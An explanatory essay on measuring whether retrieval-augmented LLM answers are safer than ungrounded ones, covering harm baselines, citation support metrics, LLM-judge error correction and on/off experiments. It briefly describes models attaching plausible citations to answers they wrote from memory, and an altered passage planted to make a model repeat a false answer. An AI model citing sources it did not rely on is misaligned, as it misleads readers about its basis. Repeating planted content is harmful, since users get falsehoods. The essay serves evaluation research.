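# What evidence would justify calling a retrieval-augmented answer safer than an ungrounded one

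## What is being compared, and what "safer" means

A large language model learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write answers. What it learned stays fixed until someone trains it again. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it writes. The answer it then writes is called retrieval-augmented. An ungrounded answer is one the model writes from its training alone.

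It is reasonable to expect a retrieval-augmented answer to be safer, because the documents can be newer than the training data and a reader can open them and check. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found evidence against a further reason, which is that answers might be expected to contain nothing dangerous if the documents they are built on don't. They noted that there had been little evidence either way.

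Part of the difficulty is that papers define "safe" differently. An and colleagues count an answer as unsafe when it helps with a harmful request. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, classify accuracy under "reliability" and use "safety" mostly for defence against attackers. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, measures the harm that could follow if someone acted on the recommendations. One system could be safer under one of these definitions and less safe under another, and both findings could be correct.

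### One question, with and without documents

Take the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?", an example from Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. Before anyone asks it, an operator has prepared a corpus, the collection of documents that the system can search. Software cuts the documents into passages and usually converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The question then goes through these steps:

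1. The user types it in. Some systems have a language model rewrite it into a better search query.
2. Search software compares the query with the stored passages. One common method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Another compares vectors, and hybrid systems do both.
3. A further model may reorder the top candidates.
4. The best few passages, often five, go to the language model together with the question and an instruction. One of them, here, is a passage on Tami Lynn, born in New Orleans in 1942.
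5. The model writes "Tami Lynn" and may add a citation that points to the passage.

An and colleagues write the last two steps as $r = G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q)$. The model $G$ produces the response $r$ from an instruction $i$, the top $k$ documents $D_k$ and the question $q$, which $\oplus$ joins into one input. Without retrieval, the expression is $r = G(i' \oplus q)$. The same model gets the same question and must rely on whatever it learned about the song in training.

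The instruction also changes, from $i$ to $i'$. A model without documents cannot follow an instruction to answer only from them, so removing retrieval usually removes that instruction too. An experimenter has to ask which of the two changes made the difference.

"Retrieval" also covers many different pipelines, so a finding about it applies only to the one tested. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of when models decline to answer, includes runs of one model, Command A, with several search set-ups. With BM25 alone, the model correctly declined 77.3% of the unanswerable questions and reached 64.8% accuracy. With hybrid search, query rewriting and reordering, its accuracy rose to 71.2%, but it correctly declined only 67.0% of the unanswerable questions.

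### Four properties of an answer

Discussions of grounded answers often conflate four properties: the answer cites a source, the source supports the claim, the claim is true, and acting on the claim does no harm. An answer can have any of the first three without having the next.

Suppose the model correctly answers "Tami Lynn" but cites a passage on New Orleans soul music that never mentions the song. The answer is correct even though its citation doesn't support it, so lacking one of these properties doesn't necessarily rule out the others. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) treats the gap between a correct answer and citations that back it as a separate problem from factual error.

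A claim is supported if it follows from the named source, but it can still be false. Setiawan constructed such a case by replacing "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" in a passage. The altered text still reads fluently and ranks high in the search, because search software scores how close a passage is to the topic and doesn't measure whether it is accurate. Someone who checked the answer "Anne Archer" against this passage would find it supported. An outdated web page would have the same effect without an attacker.

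A true answer can still be unsafe. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) uses harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, including one that asks for the materials and design of a bomb that can defeat armoured police vehicles. An accurate, well-sourced answer to that question is itself harmful. Ordinary advice can also be harmful, though less obviously. The rating scale in *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores how likely advice is to harm a particular user. Its examples of near-certain harm include advising a person with no income to take on major debt, though the same advice might suit someone with a salary.

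An answer can also do harm through what it leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM*, which covers 20 language models and 4 retrieval-based clinical tools, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A reply can be true and correctly sourced throughout but fail to tell the patient to go to hospital that night, and checking each claim in it would not catch the omission. Conversely, a false answer about who sang a soul record hurts almost nobody, so truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for an answer to be harmless.

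The distinction between correct and faithful citations applies to all four. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the document is among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal influence on the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how the causal condition can fail when a model answers from memory and then attaches a plausible source. This may make no difference to the reader of a single answer, but it matters for predicting later ones. A model that cites after the fact might have given the same answer if the document had contradicted it, so a good record of supported statements is little evidence of how the model will treat the next document.

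### Safer than what

"Safer" is a comparison, so it needs a named baseline. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's AI risk framework, says that managing the risk of systems meant to augment or replace human activity requires some baseline for comparison, and that a baseline is hard to systematize. Three baselines for retrieval are in use or should be.

The most common baseline is the same model without retrieval. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, each with and without documents. This comparison holds the model and the questions fixed, so it is the right design for measuring the effect of the documents and the accompanying instruction. It is less useful for deciding whether anyone should use the product, since the model without retrieval may not be what they would otherwise use.

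An operator who fears false statements has a cheaper option than building a search system, which is to give the model no documents and tell it to abstain when unsure. Abstaining means declining to answer, saying that the evidence is missing, or asking for clarification. This baseline can be very hard to beat. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without retrieval and on 18.6% with it. The share fell from 84.1% to 52% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only from 34.4% to 31.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A system that abstains on every question makes no false statements, so no retrieval system can do better if false statements are the only measure of safety.

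The comparison has to include coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and count the harm of leaving questions unanswered. In medicine that harm can be serious. *IatroBench* (2026), a pre-registered clinical test, scored harm from what models left out separately from harm in what they wrote. Mean omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models on its severity scale, while harm from what they wrote stayed below 0.5 for four of the six. A model told to abstain also may not do so at the right times. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), models often gave definite answers to questions with false assumptions or too little evidence.

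The remaining baseline is whatever people would otherwise use, such as a web search, a colleague or their own judgement. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three language models or any source they would normally use at home. When given the medical scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than they did. The experiment did not isolate retrieval, but it shows that a model's score on its own can be a very poor guide to whether people using it will do better than this baseline.

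*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* measured patient outcomes in a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers worked with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

A retrieval system might well make fewer false statements than the same model without retrieval, more than a model that abstains, and about as many as a web search. Only the comparison between the same model with and without retrieval can show that retrieval itself has an effect. Advice to switch to the retrieval system requires a comparison with what people would actually use instead.

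### Adding up the harm

Once the baseline has a name, the comparison can take the form of a sum. Let $s$ be a system, $t$ a type of question and $b$ a bad outcome. Then the expected harm per question is

$$H(s) = \sum_t w_t \sum_b p_s(b \mid t)\, c(b,t)$$

where $w_t$ is the share of use that questions of type $t$ make up, $p_s(b \mid t)$ is the probability that system $s$ produces outcome $b$ on such a question, and $c(b,t)$ is the severity of that outcome. Retrieval is safer than the baseline if $H$ falls. A needless refusal belongs in the sum as one more bad outcome with its own severity.

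Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Tests estimate the probabilities, while the severities are judgements. The shares of use, or how often each kind of question is asked, have to come from logs of real questions. A benchmark's choice of questions sets these shares implicitly, so a set made up entirely of harmful requests can estimate one $p$ but not the total risk.

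Suppose, for example, that ordinary factual questions make up 99.9% of use, that a wrong answer to one has severity 1, and that retrieval cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%. The other 0.1% are dangerous requests, and usable help with one has severity 100. These figures are invented, but the probabilities of unsafe help come from An and colleagues, who tested Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on harmful questions and measured 0.3% without documents and 9.2% with them.

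| | Ungrounded | Retrieval-augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from wrong answers | 0.1998 | 0.0999 |
| Harm from dangerous help | 0.0003 | 0.0092 |
| Expected harm per question | 0.2001 | 0.1091 |
| Dangerous answers per million questions | 3 | 92 |

With retrieval, expected harm falls by 45% even though dangerous answers become about thirty times as frequent, because the reduction in common, mild harm outweighs the increase in rare, severe harm. This result depends on the severity assigned to dangerous help, which no experiment in the example measured. At a severity of about 1,100, the two systems have equal expected harm, and above that retrieval is less safe, even with the same test results.

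In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) found this kind of average, "probability times consequence", misleading because it equates a likely small loss with an unlikely large one. They proposed instead to list every scenario with its probability and damage, and to plot the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage. If the curve for retrieval lies below the baseline's at every amount, retrieval is safer however heavily one weighs severe harm. In the example the curves cross, and reporting only the total hides that.

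Grading each answer on a single scale can also hide it. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) rates an answer "High" if its worst case is severe or if moderate harm is very likely, so a count of "High" answers mixes the two. A random sample of 1,000 answers from either system in the table would most likely contain no dangerous ones, so testers have to seek out dangerous questions and weight the result by how often such questions occur.

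An average over users can hide uneven harm, just as an average over questions can. NIST warns that harms may affect groups differently, and that the people harmed are not always the system's users.

### The harms at stake

Five harms recur in the research on retrieval, and different evidence bears on each.

| Harm | How it arises | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | The model invents a claim, misreads a passage or repeats an error in it | Claim-by-claim checks, on/off comparisons, audits of products |
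| Wrongly answered unanswerable questions | The documents cannot settle the question, or it has no correct answer as asked, and the model answers anyway | Tests with unanswerable questions, reported together with coverage |
| Help with dangerous requests | Documents supply the dangerous detail, or their presence weakens the model's refusals | On/off comparisons on harmful questions |
| Misleading or planted documents | A wrong passage ranks high and the model repeats it | Tests that slip altered passages in among real ones, audits of what the search returns |
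| Misplaced trust | Readers take a citation for proof and stop checking | Experiments with readers |

Evidence about one row does not necessarily apply to another. The answer "Anne Archer" would have a perfect support rate, which is the share of an answer's claims that their sources support. Stored records of the query, passages and answer do not directly measure any of the five harms, but an investigator can use them to find which step of the pipeline produced a harm.

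The list is also incomplete. Ni and colleagues name other risks, including leaks of private information from the corpus and unfair treatment of some groups. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of nuclear reactor risks, made the same complaint, that any list of scenarios is finite and so leaves something out. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category for everything nobody had thought of and asking what probability to assign it given the evidence.

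## Checking each claim against a source

A checker can test whether an answer reports its documents accurately by splitting it into claims and comparing each one with its source. The result is usually a support rate, the share of claims that the sources support. This is useful evidence about a retrieval system, but it can't show by itself that retrieval made the answer safer, because an ungrounded answer has no documents to check it against.

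### From an answer to a score

A person or a language model can carry out each of these steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, each holding one piece of information. Examples and hypotheticals contain nothing to check, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that counting them as claims can penalise a model unfairly.
2. Restore the context each claim needs. Nobody can check "She was born there in 1942" by itself, but anyone can check "Tami Lynn was born in New Orleans in 1942". *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) calls this decontextualization, which means rewording a claim so that it makes sense without the original document.
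3. Pair the claim with its source. This can be the passages that the sentence cites, or everything the search returned. Under the stricter rule, a claim can fail merely because the model cited the wrong passage.
4. Label the claim as having full, partial or no support.
5. Combine the labels into a score.

The order of splitting a sentence and restoring its context can vary. A prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model restore context first. The prompt also lets the model stop and return "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized", so it doesn't have to guess who a pronoun like "she" refers to.

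Splitting an answer into separate claims can lose a qualification. Suppose an answer correctly limits a dose of 4 g a day to adults over 50 kg. If the splitter turns this into "adults can take up to 4 g a day", the checker will mark the answer down for the splitter's omission. *TriQua* (2026) keeps such conditions attached to the main fact and checks the whole as one item. It also compares several splitting methods. Of these, VeriScore produced the highest share of claims that could stand alone, but did less well on whether the claims followed from the original text. Adding context to make a claim stand alone may therefore sometimes introduce information that wasn't in the answer.

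Some checkers save work by labeling whole sentences instead of splitting them into claims. In *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) object that one unsupported claim can then cause a whole sentence to be marked unsupported, even if its other claims are supported. A system could raise its score by writing unnaturally short sentences with one claim each.

### One answer worked by hand

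Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol they can take, and the system replies with this invented answer, in which letters mark the citations:

> Paracetamol treats pain and fever, and adults can take up to 4 g a day (A). They can take it with ibuprofen (B, C). It usually starts to work within an hour.

The passages are invented too. Passage A reads: "Paracetamol treats pain and fever. Adults who weigh over 50 kg can take up to 4 g a day." Passage B reads: "Adults can take paracetamol and ibuprofen together." Passage C only explains what kind of medicine ibuprofen is.

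| Claim, with context restored | Cited passages | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol treats pain | A | Full |
| Paracetamol treats fever | A | Full |
| Adults can take up to 4 g of paracetamol a day | A | Partial |
| Adults can take paracetamol with ibuprofen | B, C | Full |
| Paracetamol usually starts to work within an hour | None | None |

Three of the five claims have full support, so the support rate is 60%. The claim about the daily limit has only partial support because the answer dropped the condition on weight. It is also the claim most likely to hurt someone, since a lighter adult could take too much. The last claim has no support, but it may well be true, and an error there would probably matter less. The support rate counts these two claims equally despite the difference in severity.

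### Citation recall and citation precision

Two common pairs of measures assess sentences and their citations. The earlier pair comes from the ALCE benchmark, presented in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support, and citation precision measures how many of the citations contribute to that support.

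Let an answer have $n$ statements, and let statement $s_i$ cite the set of passages $C_i$. The function $\phi(a, b)$ equals 1 if text $b$ follows from text $a$, and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues had a classifier compute it. Each statement gets a recall of

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\mathrm{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

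where $\mathrm{concat}(C_i)$ joins the cited passages into one text. A citation $c_{ij}$ is irrelevant, written $u_{ij} = 1$, if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations still support the statement without it:

$$\phi(c_{ij}, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\mathrm{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{ij}\}), s_i) = 1$$

The scores for the whole answer are then

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{citation precision} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j r_i (1 - u_{ij})}{\sum_i |C_i|}$$

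In the paracetamol answer, only the sentence about ibuprofen has a recall of 1, so citation recall is 1/3. Of the three citations, A scores 0 because its sentence isn't fully supported, and C scores 0 because B fully supports the same sentence without it. Only B counts, so citation precision is also 1/3.

The other pair gives credit for partial support. The retrieval-augmented generation tracks of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations supported by NIST, adapted it from a 2023 audit of search engines. Let $w_i$ be 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and let $m$ be the number of sentences with at least one citation. When assessors judge one citation per sentence, the scores are

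$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{m}, \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{n}$$

The three sentences about paracetamol get 0.5, 1 and 0. Weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 75%, and weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 50%. The same answer has now scored 33%, 50%, 60% and 75%, so two published support rates are comparable only if the same rule produced them.

The unit matters just as much when a reader relies on the whole answer. If 98% of claims are right and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$ chance of being entirely right. If a system gets 97% of its claims right but makes only 10 per answer, that chance rises to about 74%.

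Errors are unlikely to be independent, because one bad passage can make several claims wrong. If each answer contains 20 claims and 98% of all claims are correct, the share of answers without an error could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 60% if every error falls in a different answer, and 98% if the errors are concentrated in answers that are wrong throughout. An evaluation therefore has to report the share of answers without an error as well as the share of correct claims.

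### What the TREC assessors found

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison of human and automated support labels, covering 45 submitted systems and 36 topics from recent search logs. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the assessors judged only the first because reading them all would have cost too much. A sentence without citations automatically counted as having no support.

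For 22 topics, NIST's assessors labelled 6,742 sentences from scratch, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the same ones:

| Support | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| None | 34.7% | 18.0% |

According to the assessors, the best system had a weighted precision of 0.793. The organisers' GPT-4o baseline reached 0.654, but its weighted recall was only 0.401 because many of its sentences had no citations.

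The assessors and the automated judge, GPT-4o, chose the same label 56% of the time. Given how often each used each label, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.33. On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of this increase may come from assessors deferring to the label they had seen, so the 72% figure is weaker evidence that the judge is accurate.

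To test whether the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human assessors were GPT-4o's mistakes, Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch. On the pairs from the 22 topics, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. The original assessors had sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as overlooking the end of a sentence or labeling a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme.

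These percentages describe only cases that were already in dispute, and one more reader can't settle who was right. But they make it hard to use a single set of human labels as the standard. A second language model, Llama-3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more often than the independent person did, but models may share the same errors, so agreement between two of them is weak confirmation.

Thakur and colleagues found much better agreement on which systems were best. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.79. This supports using an automated judge to find the stronger systems among many, but not to estimate how many claims lack support. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) points out that a judge can correlate perfectly with people and still be systematically lenient.

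In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) used longer questions and, for 17 of them, compared scores from NIST's assessors with scores from another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B. The resulting system rankings again largely agreed, but the model gave nearly every system a higher score than the assessors did.

The gap between the assessors' scores and the automated judge's varied by system, though. The assessors gave *gpt41* a weighted precision of 0.57, and the automated judge gave it 0.63. For *hltcoe-gpt5.searcher*, the scores were 0.41 and 0.68. The assessors therefore put *gpt41* well ahead, while the automated judge put it behind. A high correlation across dozens of systems doesn't guarantee the right answer when someone wants to know which of two particular systems is safer.

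This problem may persist with newer judges. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a small assistant for questions about student policies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average groundedness score was 1.667 and the human average was 1.632. But kappa for the individual labels was 0.400, so errors in opposite directions must largely have cancelled out. Agreement on correctness was lower, at 0.144, and there the judge gave noticeably higher scores than the people did.

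### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people have checked a sample of the judge's labels, an evaluator can correct the overall rate. This requires two labels, so the evaluator first has to decide whether partial support counts as supported. Let $\theta$ be the true share of unsupported claims. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that the judge flags an unsupported claim, and specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that it passes a supported one. The judge will flag a share of

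$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, originally published in 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to automated judges. With 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity and 12% of claims flagged, the estimate is

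$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.75} \approx 9.3\%$$

Out of 1,000 claims, about 93 would be unsupported, and the judge would catch 75 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 907 supported claims. More than a third of its 120 flags would therefore be false alarms, even though it judges 95% of supported claims correctly.

The corrected share of unsupported claims is sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the evaluator estimated the 95% specificity from 200 supported claims, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 92% to 98%. The corrected share then runs from 5.6% to 12.8%, before allowing for error in the other numbers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as judges get worse. The variance of the estimate grows with $1/J^2$, where $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$ measures the judge's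 quality. This factor is 1.8 at $J = 0.75$ and 11 at $J = 0.3$.

When comparing systems, the evaluator should also have people check a sample of claims from each one and correct each system's rate separately, because the judge may make different errors on each. Suppose 9.3% of claims are unsupported in both systems, but the judge's specificity is 95% on one and 90% on the other. The judge will flag 12% of claims from the first and 16.5% from the second, a difference due entirely to its own errors. The uneven scores in the 2025 TREC track suggest that this is a practical concern.

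An error rate measured on ordinary answers would no longer apply after someone has used the judge to improve a system. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one the automatic judge scored highest for citation recall. On one set of questions, the judge's score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the score from human raters rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%, so nearly half of the apparent gain was missing from the human ratings. The procedure had selected some answers because the judge was wrong about them.

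Any correction is limited by the accuracy of the human labels it uses. If those labels contain errors of the kind Thakur and colleagues found, the formula estimates the support rate that human checkers would have reported, which may differ from the true rate.

### Separating retrieval errors from writing errors

A poor answer can score well even when its support rate is measured accurately. A system that copies its best passage word for word and cites it will have almost perfect citations, whether or not the passage answers the question. Gao and colleagues therefore scored fluency and correctness as well. At TREC in 2025, the system that human assessors gave the highest support score, 0.84, conveyed only 6% of the facts considered vital to a good answer, the lowest share among the 20 systems that assessors checked for such facts. The system that conveyed the most, 39%, had a support score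 of 0.36.

In *RAGCHECKER*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) add a reference answer, written in advance and assumed to be complete and correct. They split both the reference and the system's answer into claims and look for each claim in the other answer and in the retrieved passages. Where a claim appears determines the diagnosis:

| Reference answer | Retrieved passages | System's answer | Diagnosis |
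|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Absent | The search missed the fact |
| Present | Present | Absent | The model had the fact and left it out |
| Present | Absent | Present | The model supplied the fact from training |
| Absent | Present | Present | The model repeated wrong or irrelevant material from a passage |
| Absent | Absent | Present | The model invented the claim |

The operator should respond to these errors differently. A better search engine could fix the error in the top row, but it wouldn't help a model that doesn't use the facts retrieved for it.

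Ru and colleagues applied this to eight systems, combining two search methods with four language models, on 4,162 questions in ten subject areas. With GPT-4 as the writer, replacing the BM25 word search with a stronger vector search increased the share of reference claims found in the passages from 74.0% to 83.5%. Invented claims fell from 8.7% to 5.7% of the answer, but claims that GPT-4 took from relevant passages and that didn't match the reference rose from 26.2% to 28.9%. The overall share of correct claims therefore barely changed, from 61.0% to 62.0%.

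The system that combined the better search with Llama3-70B had the highest support rate of the eight. The passages supported 95.9% of its claims, but only 60.6% matched the reference. A further 36.0% were in the passages but not in the reference, and 3.3% were invented. The support rate includes that 36.0%, so on its own it would make the system look nearly flawless.

The 36% of its claims counted as errors may include true ones, because this method counts a true statement as an error if the reference omits it. Martin and colleagues identify this problem in any evaluation based on a human-written reference. Llama3-70B also extracted and checked the claims, so it was judging its own answers. The result is not a rate of falsehood, but it does show that a support rate of 96% is weak evidence of correctness.

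### Why support cannot settle the comparison

An ungrounded answer has no retrieved passages, so its support rate is undefined. Under the TREC rules, an answer without citations gets a weighted recall of 0, and its weighted precision is zero divided by zero. If an evaluator used these measures to compare the two answers, the retrieval-augmented answer would win by definition, even if every sentence of the ungrounded answer were true.

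A model can answer from its training and have sources found afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT in 2023, using software that matched each statement to the most similar of 100 retrieved passages and cited that passage. They compared the results with answers that ChatGPT wrote with five passages in its prompt. The comparison used three sets of questions: ambiguous factual questions (ASQA), questions whose answers are lists (QAMPARI), and questions from an online forum that need longer explanations (ELI5).

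| Questions | Correctness, with passages | Correctness, from training | Citation recall, with passages | Citation recall, sources added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 26.7 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 | 32.9 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 | 18.6 | 51.1 | 15.5 |

The answers written with passages had far better citation recall on all three sets, but their correctness was slightly better on one set and clearly worse on the other two. Gao and colleagues looked at individual answers and found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model. When the model answered without passages, it often wrote correct statements that resembled nothing in the search results, so the software had trouble finding a source for them.

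The models are old, so these figures shouldn't be taken as an estimate of what retrieval does now. The correctness scores in the table also measure how much of the expected answer appeared, so a model can raise them by writing more without making fewer false statements. On QAMPARI, Gao and colleagues also measured the share of listed items that were right, which was 20.8% with passages and 19.8% without. The experiment does show that one method can score higher on support while another scores higher on correctness.

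A fair comparison has to check the truth of both answers against the same independent reference, not just the corpus that the retrieval system searches. A checker who used Setiawan's altered passage as the reference would mark the retrieval-augmented answer "Anne Archer" true and the ungrounded answer "Tami Lynn" false.

The checker also has to split both answers into claims in the same way and, where possible, not know which system wrote which answer. Hiding the citations helps, since they would reveal which answer used retrieval. Claims that the reference doesn't cover need a separate label or a further search, because counting them as false would penalise whichever system writes more. In specialised fields, the checking may require experts, who have annotated medical answers for this purpose.

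The reference must also include conditions and exceptions. If it gives only 4 g as the daily limit for paracetamol, the answer that dropped the condition on weight will pass. To catch omissions, the checker must also look for each of the reference's claims in the answer, as Ru and colleagues do.

An evaluator who measures both truth and support can sort the claims in a retrieval-augmented answer. A false claim that a retrieved passage supports suggests a problem in the corpus or the search, while a false claim without support is an error the model introduced. True claims without support don't harm a reader who believes them, but they are harder to verify. An ungrounded answer has no retrieved passages to check for support, so the two kinds of answer can be compared only on truth.

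### Citations attached after the answer

Support checks also can't show whether the model used the document it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that agrees. The citation passes a support check even though the document played no part in the answer. The model may also cite a document merely because it contains the word "Berlin", even if it doesn't support the answer, and a support check will catch that error.

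*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reproduces an earlier test for post-rationalized citations and adds a missing control. It also notes a gap in the evidence on newer systems trained to search while reasoning. The papers that introduced three of these systems, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, report answer quality but not how many citations are faithful.

Citations are unfaithful when the model didn't rely on the documents it cites. This is a problem if the support rate is meant to show that the documents improved the answer, because a model that already knew the answer would have been just as right without them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* conjectures that judging faithfulness requires both the citations and the process that produced them. The finished text contains only the citations, so an experimenter has to change or remove the documents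 and see whether the answer changes.

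## Experiments that switch retrieval on and off

The most direct way to measure what documents contribute is an on/off comparison, in which the same model answers the same questions with and without retrieval. If question $i$ scores $y_i^{\text{on}}$ with retrieval and $y_i^{\text{off}}$ without it, the estimated effect over $N$ questions is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i^{\text{on}} - y_i^{\text{off}}\right)$$

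A hard question tends to lower the scores both with and without retrieval, so comparing the two scores on the same question removes much of the noise caused by differences in difficulty. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), experts rated answers to questions about oral cancer, and differences between the questions accounted for 71% of the variation in accuracy.

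### What has to stay the same

An experimenter can attribute a difference in safety to retrieval only if nothing else changed, including answer length, which is easy to overlook. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked models to list the hazards in laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o-mini outscored the larger GPT-4o when answer length was unrestricted, but scored lower when each model had to list exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards. Its unrestricted answers were longer, which gave it more chances to name a hazard on the answer key.

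Retrieval can also change the length of answers. In Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, answers averaged 484 words without retrieval and 264 with it. Shorter answers have an advantage if one error fails the whole answer, and a disadvantage if the score rewards coverage. A shared length limit helps only if it is low enough to constrain the answers. Otherwise, the experimenter can adjust the scores for length afterwards, though this also removes any real benefit of retrieval making answers shorter.

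The prompt is harder to make equivalent across conditions. Vollmer and colleagues gave the model the same system prompt in both, so the instructions did not change along with the documents. But the prompt asked for recommendation grades (the guideline's ratings of how strong its advice is) where possible. A model with the guideline can look these up, while a model without it has to remember them, leave them out or make them up. The prompt also asked the model to be open about uncertainty, but the instructions were still harder to follow without documents. A second condition without retrieval, using a prompt written for a model that has no documents, would show how much this affects the results.

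Both conditions also need the same model version, randomness setting and scoring. Providers update hosted models, so conditions run months apart could use different models. The scorers should not know which answers used retrieval, but this blinding can fail even when the experimenter removes every citation.

### Two medical studies with opposite results

Vollmer and colleagues wrote 50 questions from a German guideline on oral cavity cancer and tested five models on them, with and without passages from the guideline. The retrieval system combined keyword matching with vector search, reranked the top 20 passages and gave the model the best five. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, used as an automated judge, compared each answer with a reference answer that reviewers had taken from the guideline. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged a hallucination if the answer contradicted the reference or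 established knowledge, or made up specifics.

| Model | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Hallucination, off | Hallucination, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

Across the five models, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance, although a model that starts at 4.18 can gain at most 0.82 on this scale. The share of answers with a hallucination also fell on 25 further questions from the same guideline (32% to 1%) and on 20 questions from a related guideline on jaw necrosis (40% to 4%).

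In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found that retrieval made answers slightly worse. GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with and without 16 retrieved passages. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 annotations covering the relevance of the passages, the sources of the citations, the truth of each statement and whether the answers included the essential points.

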